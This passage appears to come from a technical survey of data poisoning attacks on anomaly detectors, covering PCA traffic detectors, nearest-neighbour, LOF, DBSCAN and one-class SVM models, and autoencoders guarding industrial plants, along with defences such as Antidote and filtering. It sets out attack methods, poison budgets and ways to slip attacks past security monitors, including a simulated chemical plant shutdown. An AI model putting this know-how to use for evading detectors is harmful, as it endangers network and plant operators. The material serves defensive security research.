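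Changing the threshold would not have fixed the detector, because with 20% chaff from the locally informed attacker, its trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms was already close to that of random guessing. The false-alarm rate also fell along with the detection rate, so an operator watching for a rise in false alarms, as Kloft and Laskov recommend for centroid detectors, would have seen no sign of the poisoning.

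Rubinstein and colleagues found that keeping more components doesn't help either. This is probably because the chaff only needs more variance than the weakest component the detector keeps, and each additional component has less variance than the one before.

The damage depends on chaff aimed along the target flow. PCA stayed relatively stable under the unoptimised contamination that Ozbek and colleagues tested.

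### Poisoning week by week

In the one-week attack, the detector trains on everything it receives. Nelson also tested a detector that retrains each week on the previous week's traffic, after discarding every time interval it had flagged. The attacker starts with a little chaff and adds more each week, a strategy the group named "Boiling Frog".

When traffic on the attacked links grew by 5% a week, the false-negative rate reached 50% after three weeks. With 15% growth it passed 70% in the same time, and with 2% growth it passed 50% within ten weeks. The detector rejected only about 5% of the chaff in the slower attacks. With 15% growth it rejected much more at first, but after a month the poisoned model rejected as little as in the slower attacks.

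Nelson contrasts the 5% schedule with the one-week attack, which needed about 18% extra traffic to reach the same 50%. Three weekly increases of 5% compound to nearly 16%, so the difference is smaller than it looks. The attacker's main advantage is that no single week looks very different from the one before.

These figures come from simulated traffic. Nelson fitted daily and weekly cycles to the Abilene flows and added random noise and occasional harmless anomalies, so the underlying pattern never changed. The real traffic changed so much over the six months that PCA often performed poorly from one week to the next even without poison. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues, in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, had also found PCA hard to tune on real networks with no attacker involved. Nelson argues that poisoning that works under ideal conditions for PCA should also work under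 worse ones. That is plausible, but the exact number of weeks may differ on a real network, where natural changes could speed up the attack or undo part of it.

### Replacing variance with a median

Ordinary PCA is easy to poison because variance depends on squared distances. A point at a distance of 5.2 contributes 27 times as much as a point at a distance of 1. Antidote instead uses PCA-Grid, a method by Croux and colleagues that looks for the directions with the largest median absolute deviation (MAD):

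MAD = median of |rᵢ − median(r)|

Here the rᵢ are the positions of the data points along a direction. For bell-shaped data, the MAD times 1.4826 equals the standard deviation. The MAD's breakdown point is 50%, the highest possible. PCA-Grid also replaces the mean with the spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data points.

In the two-dimensional example with 10% poison, the scaled MAD is 1.75 along x and 1.13 along y, however far out the poison lies. The component therefore never switches to y, but it leans slightly toward the poison because the MAD is largest in a direction where the poisoned points fall just outside the middle half of the data. By this calculation, the component turns about 17 degrees for poison at 5.2 and only 9 degrees for poison at 10. Even at 17 degrees, an attack along y keeps 96% of its residual.

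Nelson's group also had to replace the threshold, because the Q-statistic badly underestimated the spread of PCA-Grid's residuals and would have flagged too much normal traffic. Antidote fits a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a bell curve, to the squared residuals. It sets the threshold at their median plus a multiple of a spread estimated from their MAD, so a few extreme points can't raise it much.

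For any amount of chaff, Antidote missed about half as many attacks as ordinary PCA. With 10% chaff from the locally informed attacker, Antidote's trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms stayed close to ideal. It did better than PCA on most of the 144 flows, and where PCA did better, both detectors were nearly perfect. The robust components also removed the weakness, unrelated to poisoning, on the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles.

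The globally informed attack was the most damaging one against PCA but the least effective against Antidote. Random chaff worked about as well against Antidote as it had against PCA. It shifts roughly half of the measurements by a constant amount, which leaves two clusters of similar size, and a median offers little protection when half the data has moved.

Antidote was also more resistant to gradual poisoning. When the chaff grew by 1% or 2% a week, Antidote missed fewer than 20% of attacks after ten weeks. Faster growth did the most damage within a few weeks and then became less effective, because Antidote filtered out more and more of the chaff before retraining.

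Antidote was slightly worse than PCA on clean data but better once the data contained 5% chaff. It also takes more computation, because ordinary PCA's directions can be computed exactly and efficiently, but the direction with the largest MAD cannot. PCA-Grid instead tries many angles and gradually narrows the search. Because Antidote gives less weight to patterns found in a minority of the data, it could also neglect legitimate ones that occur only part of the time, such as weekend traffic, although the small loss on clean data suggests that this had little effect on Abilene.

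However, none of the chaff was optimised against Antidote. The globally informed attacker optimised its chaff using variance, which Antidote doesn't use. Nelson left open what the worst-case attack on Antidote would be. He thought no poisoning strategy was likely to disable it completely, but an attacker who knew that Antidote used the MAD could probably do better than those in the tests.

### Altered measurements and later robust methods

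An attacker who can alter the stored measurements can do more damage than one who can only add traffic. Li, Lai and Cui (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning*, calculate how far such an attacker can rotate the components when the total change to the data is limited. The maximum rotation depends on that limit and on how much the data varies along the last component kept and the first one left out. If the data varies by nearly the same amount along both, a small change is enough to swap them.

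In the two-dimensional example, the attacker could shrink every x value by a quarter and stretch every y value by half. Both standard deviations would then be 1.5, and the slightest further change would turn the component by 90 degrees. The typical (root-mean-square) change per point is only 0.71, and no point becomes an outlier. Using a median would not protect against this attack, because the attacker has altered all the data.

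Several later methods make PCA robust under other assumptions about the bad data. *Bi-Level Poisoning Attack Model and Countermeasure for Appliance Consumption Data* (2021) uses a form of *robust PCA* to protect smart-home readings. The method splits a table of measurements into a simple underlying pattern and a small number of large errors. Standard algorithms for this are slow, so the paper uses a faster approximation. Chaff on a single flow doesn't fit the method's assumption about errors well, because it adds the same amount to every link on the route and so forms a simple pattern of its own, which the method might keep as part of normal traffic.

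*Robust Randomized Low-Rank Approximation with Row-Wise Outlier Detection* (2025) tolerates corruption in almost half of a table's rows, which could be measurements from particular time intervals. It assumes that the corrupt rows are large enough to distinguish from clean ones. That assumption would hold for a crude attack with a few enormous bursts of chaff, but a gradual poisoner keeps each row close to normal.

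*RANSAC Revisited* (2025) makes no such assumption about size. Its attacker inspects the clean samples, removes a fixed fraction and replaces them with arbitrary points, and the method tries to recover the few directions that contain most of the remaining data. Even if an anomaly detector recovered these directions, an attacker could still raise its threshold, which also comes from the training data. In the two-dimensional example, the attacker spent three of the four weeks raising the threshold before the component moved at all.

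## Nearest-neighbour, density and one-class SVM detectors

Neighbour and density detectors keep the training points and score a new input mainly by the few closest to it, so a poisoner only needs to change the data around the target. To change a centroid or principal component, which summarises the whole training set, a poisoner has to outweigh a lot of normal data. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) can behave in either way, depending on its settings.

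### How neighbours determine the score

The simplest rule uses the distance from an input x to its k-th nearest training point:

score(x) = dₖ(x)

Some detectors use the single nearest point (k = 1) or the average distance to the k nearest points. A fixed distance threshold works badly if normal data is dense in one region and sparse in another. The local outlier factor (LOF) therefore compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours:

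reach(x, o) = max(dₖ(o), ‖x − o‖)

density(x) = 1 / (mean of reach(x, o) over the k nearest neighbours o)

LOF(x) = (mean density of the k neighbours) / density(x)

A point in an evenly filled region has a LOF of about 1, and an isolated point has a higher one.

DBSCAN is a clustering method with two settings, a radius ε and a minimum number of points m. A core point has at least m points within ε of it. Core points within ε of one another belong to the same cluster, and any other point within ε of a core point joins that core point's cluster. DBSCAN flags all remaining points as outliers. It uses the same density threshold everywhere, whereas LOF adjusts to the density of each neighbourhood.

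### Five copies of the target

Suppose a target lies 10 units from the nearest normal points, which are about 1 unit from their own neighbours, and k is 5. The formulas give these scores after an attacker adds near-copies of the target to the training data:

| Near-copies added | Distance to nearest point | Distance to fifth-nearest | Mean distance to five nearest | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
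| 1 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

With a threshold of 3, one copy defeats the nearest-point rule, four defeat the average and LOF, and five defeat the fifth-nearest rule. These numbers are the same for 500 and 50,000 normal points, as long as the extra normal points lie no closer to the target. Five copies make up 1% of the smaller training set but 0.01% of the larger one. By contrast, moving a centroid a given distance takes a hundred times as much poison if there is a hundred times as much normal data.

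The copies do not change scores elsewhere in the space. The detector still catches other attacks and raises no extra false alarms, so an operator who monitors its overall accuracy will not notice the poisoning.

Raising k in proportion to the size of the training set forces the attacker to add more poisoned points. With k = 500 and 50,000 training points, the attacker again needs to poison about 1% of the data. However, the detector would then also flag any unusual but legitimate activity with fewer than about 500 training examples.

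### Getting the copies into the training set

A detector that learns only from points it has accepted would reject the copies, because they look as anomalous as the target. The attacker can get around this by adding points in steps toward the target. In the example, with the fifth-nearest rule and a threshold of 3, the attacker can add five points 3 units from the normal data, then five at 6 units and five at 9, waiting for the detector to retrain after each group. The target at 10 units is then close enough to five training points to pass. This takes 15 points instead of five, but the number still doesn't depend on the amount of normal data. Unlike with a centroid, new normal data doesn't undo the attack unless the detector discards the poisoned points.

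Subsampling is a bigger obstacle. Many detectors store only part of their training data because searching all of it takes too long. A detector that keeps a random 1% of 50,000 points is very unlikely to keep all five copies. The attacker would need about 500 copies, or 1% of the data, for an even chance that at least five survive.

PatchCore, which looks for defects in photographs of manufactured parts, represents each photograph as a grid of small patches and compares new patches with stored ones. It chooses which patches to store by farthest-first selection rather than at random, repeatedly adding the patch farthest from those already chosen. This covers the full range of normal appearance with few patches, but it also tends to select outliers.

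Chae, Wang and Qin (2026), in *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection*, measured how strong this preference is. They added defective images until these made up about 5% of the training data, then stored 1% of all patches. Random selection kept defective patches in proportion to their number. Farthest-first selection over-represented them by a factor of 16 to 41, depending on the dataset and image features. In the most extreme run, almost 44% of all defective patches ended up in the stored 1%. When selection ran separately within each image, the factor was only about 3.

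Farthest-first selection would usually keep only one of five near-copies, because once that one is stored, the others are very close to it. One copy is enough to defeat PatchCore's original scoring rule, which uses only the distance to the nearest stored patch. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) instead averages the distances to the nine nearest patches to reduce the effect of one bad entry, so a single stored copy would lower the target's score by only a ninth.

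Removing duplicates stops exact copies but not slightly different ones. If the detector merges points less than 0.1 units apart, the attacker can place five points 0.2 units apart around the target and still bring the target's score far below a threshold of 3. A much larger merging distance would also remove many of the normal points that show where the data is dense.

### Cleaning the data first

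Chae and colleagues also tested a filter called CleanCon, which keeps the half of the training images that can best be reproduced from patches of the others. It reduced the share of defective patches in memory from 4–9% to almost zero. Average precision in locating defects improved in all 12 comparisons, and the average gain in each of the four settings was between 0.4 and 4.3 percentage points. Keeping 80% of the images let more defective patches into memory in 11 of the 12 comparisons but worked better still in all of them, evidently because the stricter filter also discards useful normal examples.

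These were ordinary defects, and nobody had chosen them to hide a particular target. A handful of stored patches may hardly affect average precision and still hide one kind of defect completely. Repeated poison might also get through CleanCon's filter, which compares each image with 20 random samples, each holding a fifth of the training images, and uses the median result. If five images contain the same unusual mark, a sample that leaves out the one being checked has a 59% chance of containing at least one of the other four, so more than half of the comparisons would typically find a match.

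*SoftPatch+* (2024) removes suspicious patches rather than whole images, which saves normal data because a defect usually covers only a small part of a picture. But any filter that judges a point by its neighbours can fail when the neighbours are poison too. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) found this problem when it used local outlier scores to look for poisoned examples in the training data of an image-text matching model. Two of the scores stayed fairly stable up to 5% poison. At higher rates, the nearest neighbours of a poisoned example increasingly included other poison, and the scores needed a larger k to work well.

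An attacker can also design poison to pass such filters. In *Stronger data poisoning attacks break data sanitization defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2021) evaded several types of filter, including nearest-neighbour ones. By adding 3% poisoned data, they raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%.

### The boundary of a one-class SVM

A one-class SVM defines its boundary through a score, which measures how similar an input is to the training points:

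g(x) = α₁K(x₁, x) + α₂K(x₂, x) + … + αₙK(xₙ, x) − ρ

It accepts the input if g(x) is zero or more. Training chooses the weights αᵢ and the offset ρ. The most common similarity measure is the Gaussian kernel,

K(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²)

which is 1 for identical points and falls toward 0 as they move apart. A large γ makes the kernel narrow, so that only very close points count as similar.

The operator also sets an outlier fraction q, the largest fraction of training points that may fall outside the boundary. The weights add up to 1, and none can exceed 1/(qn), where n is the number of training points, which limits the influence of a small group. With q = 0.02, five copies of a target can have a combined weight of up to 0.5 in a training set of 500 points, but only 0.005 in a set of 50,000.

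How much weight the copies need depends on the kernel. Suppose the target has no similarity to the normal data, and let s be the weighted average similarity among the normal points that support the boundary. If the copies have a total weight of A, training minimises

A² + s(1 − A)²

The minimum lies at A = s/(1 + s), and the detector accepts the copies if the cap allows them that much weight. They can have a total weight of at most their share of the training data divided by q, so the share they need is roughly

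q × s/(1 + s)

For q = 0.02, this gives:

| Similarity s among the normal points | Share needed | Copies among 500 normal points | Copies among 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (wide kernel) | 1% | about 5 | about 505 |
| 0.1 | 0.18% | 1 | about 91 |
| 0.01 (narrow kernel) | 0.02% | 1 | about 10 |

A one-class SVM with a wide kernel still flags the target after an attacker adds a few copies of it to the training data, because the copies must make up a fixed share of that data to hide it. Narrowing the kernel makes the SVM fit individual training points, so hiding the target becomes almost as easy as with a nearest-neighbour detector. The calculation covers only copies of the target, and an optimised attack may need fewer points.

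### Estimating the minimum amount of poison

In the Purdue doctoral thesis *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, Bhargava (2019) estimates how many poisoned points an attacker needs to hide one target from DBSCAN, LOF or a one-class SVM. The estimates rely on the general distribution of the data because the defender doesn't know the target in advance.

Against DBSCAN, an attacker could simply put m points around the target, but they would form a new cluster that the operator could easily spot. Bhargava's attack instead builds a chain of core points from an existing cluster to the target. If the target lies a distance d from the cluster, the chain needs

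m × d/(2ε) points, with d/(2ε) rounded up

because m points can serve two neighbouring links of the chain. An attacker who knows the training data can subtract any normal points that already lie in the gap.

Against LOF, adding k points around the target is always enough to make it look normal. Some normal points may already be close enough to help, so the estimated number of poisoned points needed is k minus the expected number of those normal points. An attacker who knows the training data places each poisoned point closer to the target than the target's nearest normal neighbour, but far enough from the normal points that their density doesn't rise.

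For the SVM, Bhargava developed two attacks. The heuristic attack adds points that are more anomalous than the target. Since at most a fraction q of the n training points can lie outside the boundary, adding enough of these points forces the boundary outward until it includes the target. The estimated number of points needed is therefore qn minus the number of training points that are already more anomalous than the target. The optimised attack follows the gradient of the target's score to find more effective points.

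Bhargava tested the attacks on samples of 700 normal points from datasets of network traffic, credit card payments, thyroid measurements and Yahoo service metrics. She averaged the results over ten targets for each type of attack or anomaly. The settings included m = 30 for DBSCAN, k = 20 for LOF, and usually q = 0.01 or 0.02 for the SVM with a Gaussian kernel. The table compares the measured averages with the formulas, assuming q = 0.02 and a DBSCAN target two to four radii from the cluster, and ignoring normal points that already help the attacker.

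| Detector | Measured average, 700 normal points | Formula, 700 points | Formula, 70,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBSCAN | about 42 (6%) | 60 | 60 |
| LOF | 7.6 (1.1%) | 20 | 20 |
| One-class SVM, optimised attack | about 5 (0.76%) | – | – |
| One-class SVM, heuristic attack | about 9 (1.22%) | 14 | 1,400 |

The thesis gives 1.4% for LOF, but 7.6 out of 700 is 1.1%. The SVM averages combine linear, polynomial and Gaussian kernels. With the Gaussian kernel alone, the optimised attack needed four points and the heuristic attack needed 6.3.

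On these small samples, the SVM was the easiest to poison and DBSCAN the hardest. The formulas suggest this order could change with more data, because only the SVM's estimate grows with the training set. Bhargava did not test larger sets, and an operator might well raise m or k for them, so the results don't establish a general ranking.

The full estimates, which allow for helpful normal points, predicted the measured numbers reasonably well. For DBSCAN, the estimate for an attacker who knows the training data was close, while the estimate for one who knows only its distribution was too high. For LOF and the SVM, the estimates based on the distribution were comparable to the actual effort. The poster *Poisoning Attacks Against SVM based Anomaly Detection Techniques* (Bhargava and Clifton, 2019) reports that an attacker needs only 0.01% of the training data. This is probably a misprint for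 1% (a fraction of 0.01), since 0.01% of 700 points is less than a tenth of one point.

The attacks usually lowered the false-alarm rate slightly, because the accepted region grew to include some normal points that the detector had previously flagged. A cap on false alarms would therefore not stop these attacks. However, the heuristic SVM attack depends on unfiltered training, because the current detector would flag every point the attack adds.

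Poison designed for one detector often failed against another. The chains built against DBSCAN also defeated LOF for every target in seven of the nine test groups, because they put more than 20 points near the target. They hardly ever defeated the SVM, though they contained about eight times as many points as the attack designed for it. Poison aimed at LOF rarely worked against DBSCAN. Bhargava therefore suggests combining different types of detector. This might be less effective against an attacker who knows about the combination and adds separate poison for each type. All three attacks together would make up only about 8% of the data.

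### Kernel width in an intrusion detector

In their 2014 paper, Biggio and colleagues tested how kernel width affects the poisoning of a one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel and an outlier fraction of 0.01. They represented each network packet by how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurred in it. They trained the detector on 20,000 normal packets from a web server and tested it on 20,000 from the next day, plus 205 from real intrusions.

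The poison had the same byte frequencies as the test intrusions. An attacker could produce such packets by shuffling the bytes of an intrusion, which makes it harmless but leaves the frequencies unchanged. Biggio's group added the intrusions' feature values directly to the training data, where they made up as much as half of the total, without optimising the poison against the SVM or constructing real packets.

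Without poison, the narrow kernel (γ = 0.5) detected intrusions slightly better than the wide one (γ = 0.01), but it was already worse than the wide one at about 1% poison. That amounted to about 200 poisoned packets in the training set, roughly one for each test intrusion. The narrow kernel forms a peak around every training point, so one poisoned copy of an intrusion can raise that intrusion's score considerably. The wide kernel's performance barely changed until poison made up more than 30% of the data, and then declined only slightly.

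For the second result, Biggio and colleagues measured detection at false-alarm rates of up to 10% on the test data, which depends on how the scores rank intrusions and normal packets. They did not measure what the SVM's own boundary would accept, so the result is less reassuring than it looks. With q = 0.01, at most 1% of the training points can lie outside the boundary. If 30% of the training points are poison, at least about 97% of the poison must lie inside, and so must nearly all intrusions with the same byte frequencies. The wide kernel preserved the ranking, but an operator would need clean data to set a threshold that makes use of it.

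Zhang, Cushing and Grosso (2022), in *Defending OC-SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks*, measured accuracy at the decision boundary and found much greater damage. They trained a one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel on system-call frequencies, adding 5 to 20 attack traces per 100 normal ones. The most effective strategy added the traces farthest outside the boundary first. With fewer than 10 attack traces per 100 normal ones, it reduced accuracy to as little as 0.5, which is no better than guessing on their balanced test set.

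Removing the points that DBSCAN marked as outliers before training restored accuracy almost completely. For attacks that add a new user to a Linux server, accuracy returned to 0.84, compared with 0.85 without poison. The filter used a radius of 0.3 and a minimum of 100 points, so the 91 available traces of this attack could not form a dense cluster by themselves. If the filter finds more than one cluster, it flags the data for an expert instead of removing the outliers. An attacker could avoid this check with a chain like Bhargava's, which would take about 100 points for every 0.6 units of distance between the normal data and the target. The detector had about 750 normal training traces, so a chain of 100 would add about 13 poisoned traces per 100 normal ones, which is within the range that Zhang and colleagues tested for other kinds of poison.

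## Autoencoders and neural sequence models

A flexible autoencoder can fit individual training points, including poisoned ones, much as a one-class SVM with a narrow kernel can. Its encoder compresses an input x into a short code z, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂. The reconstruction error is ‖x − x̂‖². Because the code is too short to describe every possible input, the network learns to reconstruct inputs that are common in training and reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly.

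### How poison lowers the reconstruction error

Training changes the network's weights in many small steps, each meant to reduce the total error over the training data. That total includes the error on poisoned examples, so training reduces that error too. If the network has spare capacity, it can learn to reconstruct the poison as well as the normal data, much as an HMM with spare states can memorise an inserted sequence. Without spare capacity, fitting one better means fitting the other worse, and the network usually fits the normal data better because there is far more of it.

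A simple calculation shows how tight the compromise can be. Suppose a sensor normally reads 0, the attacker wants to report a value M, and the network is so rigid that it gives the same output for both. If a fraction f of the training data consists of the false reading, the output with the smallest squared error is the average, fM. The differences between input and output are then

for the false reading: (1 − f)M

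for the normal reading: fM

The attacker needs both differences to stay within the threshold τ, because a detector that suddenly flagged normal readings would attract attention. They add up to M, so the attack can work only if M is at most 2τ, and when M equals 2τ, half of the training data has to be poison. This limit does not apply to a more flexible network, which can distinguish the two inputs and rebuild each separately.

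### Computing poison for an industrial detector

Three papers from one research group test these ideas on autoencoders that monitor industrial plants and retrain on new data. The first, *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020), considers an attacker who controls one sensor. The attacker might report a low water level while the tank is full, so that it overflows. The false readings reach both the plant's controller and the detector. The attacker knows the detector completely, but the detector trains only on data that raised no alarm. These attacks are optimised, unlike the contamination that Ozbek and colleagues used on an autoencoder and a neural sequence model.

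All three papers use the same two algorithms. Both produce whole sequences of readings rather than single points. Interpolation moves from a normal signal to the target in steps:

1. Take the sequence halfway between the last accepted poison and the target.
2. If the detector flags it, try a smaller step.
3. If the detector accepts it, add it to the training data, retrain, and check whether the target now passes.
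4. Repeat until the target passes or the steps become negligible.

Back-gradient optimisation instead calculates which change to the poison would most reduce the error on the target. The poison affects that error only through the trained weights, and training does not store the intermediate weights that led to them. The algorithm therefore runs the training backward, recovering each earlier set of weights from the next one:

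wₜ₋₁ = wₜ + α∇L(wₜ)

Here α is the step size used in training and ∇L is the gradient of the training error. Along the way, the algorithm adds up the effects a small change in the poison would have had on the weights, then uses the total to adjust the poison. If the new version raises an alarm, the algorithm adds the last acceptable version to the training data and continues with smaller adjustments. With either algorithm, the attacker also adds clean sequences if the retrained detector starts to flag normal data.

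Most industrial detectors read a signal in short overlapping windows, so one false reading appears in several of them. Kravchik and Shabtai built a wrapper around the detector that combines all the windows, so the poisoning algorithms can evaluate the poison over the entire signal.

### Ten attacks that stayed visible

Kravchik and Shabtai first tested poisoning on artificial sine waves, with a detection threshold of 0.2. When the network processed the whole signal at once, they could hide attacks only up to a size of 0.4, and hiding the largest of these required more poisoned data than clean data. Both results match the calculation for a rigid network.

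With overlapping windows, both algorithms could hide attacks at the lowest point of the wave, where a raised reading stays within the normal range. Back-gradient optimisation could hide larger attacks there than interpolation could. Neither algorithm could hide any significant attack at the highest point, where a raised reading leaves the normal range.

They then tested ten attacks from SWaT, the dataset from a scaled-down water plant, and could not hide any of them at full size. Many of these attacks go far beyond normal readings. On a scale where normal values run from 0 to 1, one false water level reached 1.814, and two attacks on a flow meter had a size of 22.6.

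Smaller versions of the attacks were easier to hide. When the detector modelled only two signals, four of the ten attacks evaded detection after Kravchik and Shabtai cut them to sizes between 0.35 and 0.55. Three of these needed one or two poisoned sequences, and the fourth needed none because its error was already below the threshold. The other six failed even at 0.25. Adding two related signals to the detector stopped three of the four successful attacks, and lowering the threshold to 0.1 stopped the remaining one.

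Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that autoencoders are robust to poisoning in this setting. They suggested that this is because physical laws tie a plant's signals together and because the network has too few weights to fit an attack without also changing its output for normal data.

### Seven attacks that succeeded

A year later, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, tested seven of the ten attacks again. With windows of two readings, interpolation hid all seven. The table gives the number of poisoned sequences each attack needed, with a limit of 300 rounds:

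| SWaT attack | Threshold | Interpolation, window of 2 | Interpolation, window of 30 | Back-gradient, window of 2 | Back-gradient, window of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: level in tank 1 rises slowly | 0.1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 7: level in tank 3 jumps up | 0.2 | 1 | 15 | 1 | 11 |
| 16: level in tank 3 falls slowly | 0.1 | 3 | failed | 1 | failed |
| 31: level in tank 4 drops | 0.1 | 11 | 39 | failed | failed |
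| 32: level in tank 3 jumps up | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 33: level in tank 1 jumps up | 0.2 | 2 | 19 | 1 | failed |
| 36: level in tank 1 drops | 0.2 | 1 | 32 | 1 | 9 |

The two slow attacks needed only one or two poisoned sequences at a threshold of 0.2, regardless of window size, so the group tested them at 0.1.

The later papers don't mention the 2020 result, so any explanation for the reversal has to come from comparing the experiments. The algorithms were the same, and the number of signals can't explain the reversal either, although the 2020 paper recommended adding more. In attacks 33 and 36, both detectors modelled the same four signals in windows of two readings with a threshold of 0.2. The 2020 detector resisted even when the attacks were reduced to 0.25, while the 2021 detector accepted them after one or two poisoned sequences.

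However, the attacks had changed. In 2020 the group used the recorded attacks, so nobody knew what the sensors would have read without them. In 2021 it applied similar changes to normal training data, so the clean signal was known exactly. It also left out the three largest attacks in the 2020 paper and limited the size of the others to the width of the normal range. A change that large can stay within the normal range if the signal starts near one end and moves toward the other.

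The 2021 detector's output layer could also only produce values between −1 and 1, and normal data was scaled to between −0.5 and 0.5. On this scale, the recorded water level of 1.814 becomes 1.314. The closest possible output, 1, is 0.314 away, so no amount of poison could have made this detector accept the original attack at a threshold of 0.2.

The group also changed how it trained the detector. In 2021 it trained on the full dataset until the error fell below 0.001, compared with 0.01 in 2020. After each round of poisoning, it resumed training from the original trained weights, using the new poison and only the most recent clean data.

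Neither paper tested these changes one at a time. The change in the attacks is probably the most important, because the sine-wave tests in both papers show the same pattern. In the 2021 tests, poisoning hid attacks of up to 0.9 at the lowest point of the wave but only up to 0.5 at the highest, which was also the output layer's limit. An attack of 0.9 is more than four times the threshold, so the network must have learned to rebuild both the normal and the false signal.

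Successful poisoning could still take a great deal of data. With the sine waves, one attack of size 0.4 at the highest point took 123 poisoned sequences, while the clean training set was as long as ten. Kravchik and colleagues found that, given unlimited time, the algorithms could hide any attack that the output layer allowed, but expected natural changes in the plant to make such slow poisoning ineffective in practice.

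### Poisoning a plant that reacts

When a false reading enters a working plant, the controllers respond to it and other signals change, which may set off the detector. This doesn't happen in a recorded dataset, where the other signals stay the same. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, studied this problem with the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant.

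One of the attacks adds 7 to the reported flow out of a vessel for almost three hours. The controller partly closes a valve in response, and liquid builds up in the vessel. When the attack ends, the sensor reports the true, much lower flow. The controller opens the valve, the liquid surges into the next vessel, and the plant shuts down after the false readings have stopped.

Poisoned sequences can also cause a shutdown too early, so the attackers trained a neural network to predict how the other signals would respond and a classifier to predict shutdowns. They usually injected poison only when the predicted chance of a shutdown was below 40%, and launched the attack only when it was above 80%.

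All four attacks succeeded, using between 4 and 11 poisoned sequences each. Three of them raised between 73 and 276 alerts without poisoning and none with it. The fourth still raised 71 alerts, down from 349, but only just before the shutdown, too late to be useful. All four attacks used interpolation because the plant's reactions made the gradients too noisy for the other algorithm.

These attackers could practice in simulation, and the data for the shutdown classifiers came from between 518 and 19,537 simulated cases per attack. Nobody could make that many attempts on a real plant unnoticed, so a real attacker would need an accurate simulator of it.

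The 2022 paper also tested attackers who know less about the detector. Experiments on sine waves applied poison computed for a network trained by plain gradient descent to networks trained with two other standard methods, Momentum and Adam. The text reports success rates of 40% with Momentum and 28% with Adam. However, the detailed results list only 16 cases in which the poison worked on the original network. It also worked in 13 of these (81%) with Momentum and 9 (56%) with Adam.

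Poison computed for the autoencoder never hid an attack from a convolutional network, which had about 5,400 weights compared with about 68,000 in a typical autoencoder in the study. The convolutional network's error on the attack fell by a similar amount to the autoencoder's, but not enough for the attack to escape detection. Kravchik and colleagues did not compute poison for the convolutional network, so that network may be just as easy to poison directly.

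### Thresholds, windows and paired detectors

The group tested three defences. Lowering the threshold made every attack harder to hide, and on SWaT the operator could set it as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms. With that threshold, a rigid network could accept false readings only if they were within 0.1 of normal.

Longer windows also made the detector harder to poison. For attack 36, increasing the window from 2 readings to 30 raised the number of poisoned sequences needed from 1 to 32 with interpolation, but only from 1 to 9 with back-gradient optimisation. Across all SWaT attacks, the detector's F1 score was only slightly lower with windows of 30 (0.828) than with single readings (0.846).

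The most effective defence in the tests was to run two detectors with different window sizes and raise an alarm if either one flagged the data. To hide a sine-wave attack of size 0.5, interpolation needed eight poisoned sequences against a detector with a window of 2, five against one with a window of 22, and 62 against the pair. The gain was smaller for an attack of size 0.4, where interpolation needed five and three sequences against the single detectors and 12 against the pair.

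In the transfer tests, when the group added all the poison to the training data at once, sequences computed for a window of 2 also defeated the detector with a window of 22. Much of the protection from using both detectors may therefore come from filtering, because both have to accept each poisoned sequence before it can enter the training data. If so, the pair would help much less when an operator trains once on unfiltered data.

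### Contaminated network traffic

Network traffic has no physical laws to tie its measurements together. Nkashama, Soltani and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems*, mixed attack traffic into the training data of six neural detectors without optimising it. These are the average F1 scores over 20 runs on two of their datasets:

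| Detector | NSL-KDD, clean | NSL-KDD, 12% attacks | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, clean | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 12% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.941 | 0.811 | 0.630 | 0.420 |
| DUAD (autoencoder that filters its training data) | 0.917 | 0.915 | 0.675 | 0.437 |
| DAGMM (autoencoder with a density model) | 0.860 | 0.777 | 0.417 | 0.159 |
| DSEBM (energy model) | 0.934 | 0.785 | 0.329 | 0.318 |
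| NeuTraLAD (learned transformations) | 0.944 | 0.821 | 0.617 | 0.248 |
| ALAD (adversarially trained network) | 0.894 | 0.837 | 0.495 | 0.350 |

(Their third dataset, KDDCUP, is harder to interpret. It held four times as many attacks as normal connections, so they swapped the labels and treated the attacks as normal.)

DUAD repeatedly clusters its training data and keeps the clusters with little variation. This protected it almost completely from poisoning on NSL-KDD, where attacks look quite different from normal traffic. On the newer dataset, many attacks resemble normal traffic, so the filter could not separate them. DSEBM's performance hardly changed on that dataset, but it was poor even with clean data.

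Nkashama and colleagues used labelled test data to choose the threshold that gave each model its best F1 score. An operator without labelled attacks can't do this, so poisoning could do more damage in practice than these scores show.

Average scores also don't show how well a detector catches a particular attack. When "Bot" traffic, which comes from hijacked computers, made up 1% of the training data, the plain autoencoder no longer caught any of it, though its F1 score fell only from 0.63 to 0.53. An attacker may therefore be able to hide one kind of attack without any optimisation if the detector trains on unfiltered data.

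An autoencoder's design can greatly affect how well it withstands poisoning. Bovenzi, Foggia and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection Models*, compared a shallow autoencoder, a deep one and KitNET, which combines several autoencoders, on traffic from the Kitsune dataset. All three had F1 scores of about 0.97 on clean data with a false-alarm rate of 1%. When only 0.5% of the training traffic was malicious, the scores of the shallow autoencoder and KitNET fell as low as 0.2. The deep autoencoder still scored above 0.5 with 10% malicious traffic. This result fits poorly with Kravchik and Shabtai's suggestion that having few weights protects a detector, although they studied optimised poison in a very different kind of data.

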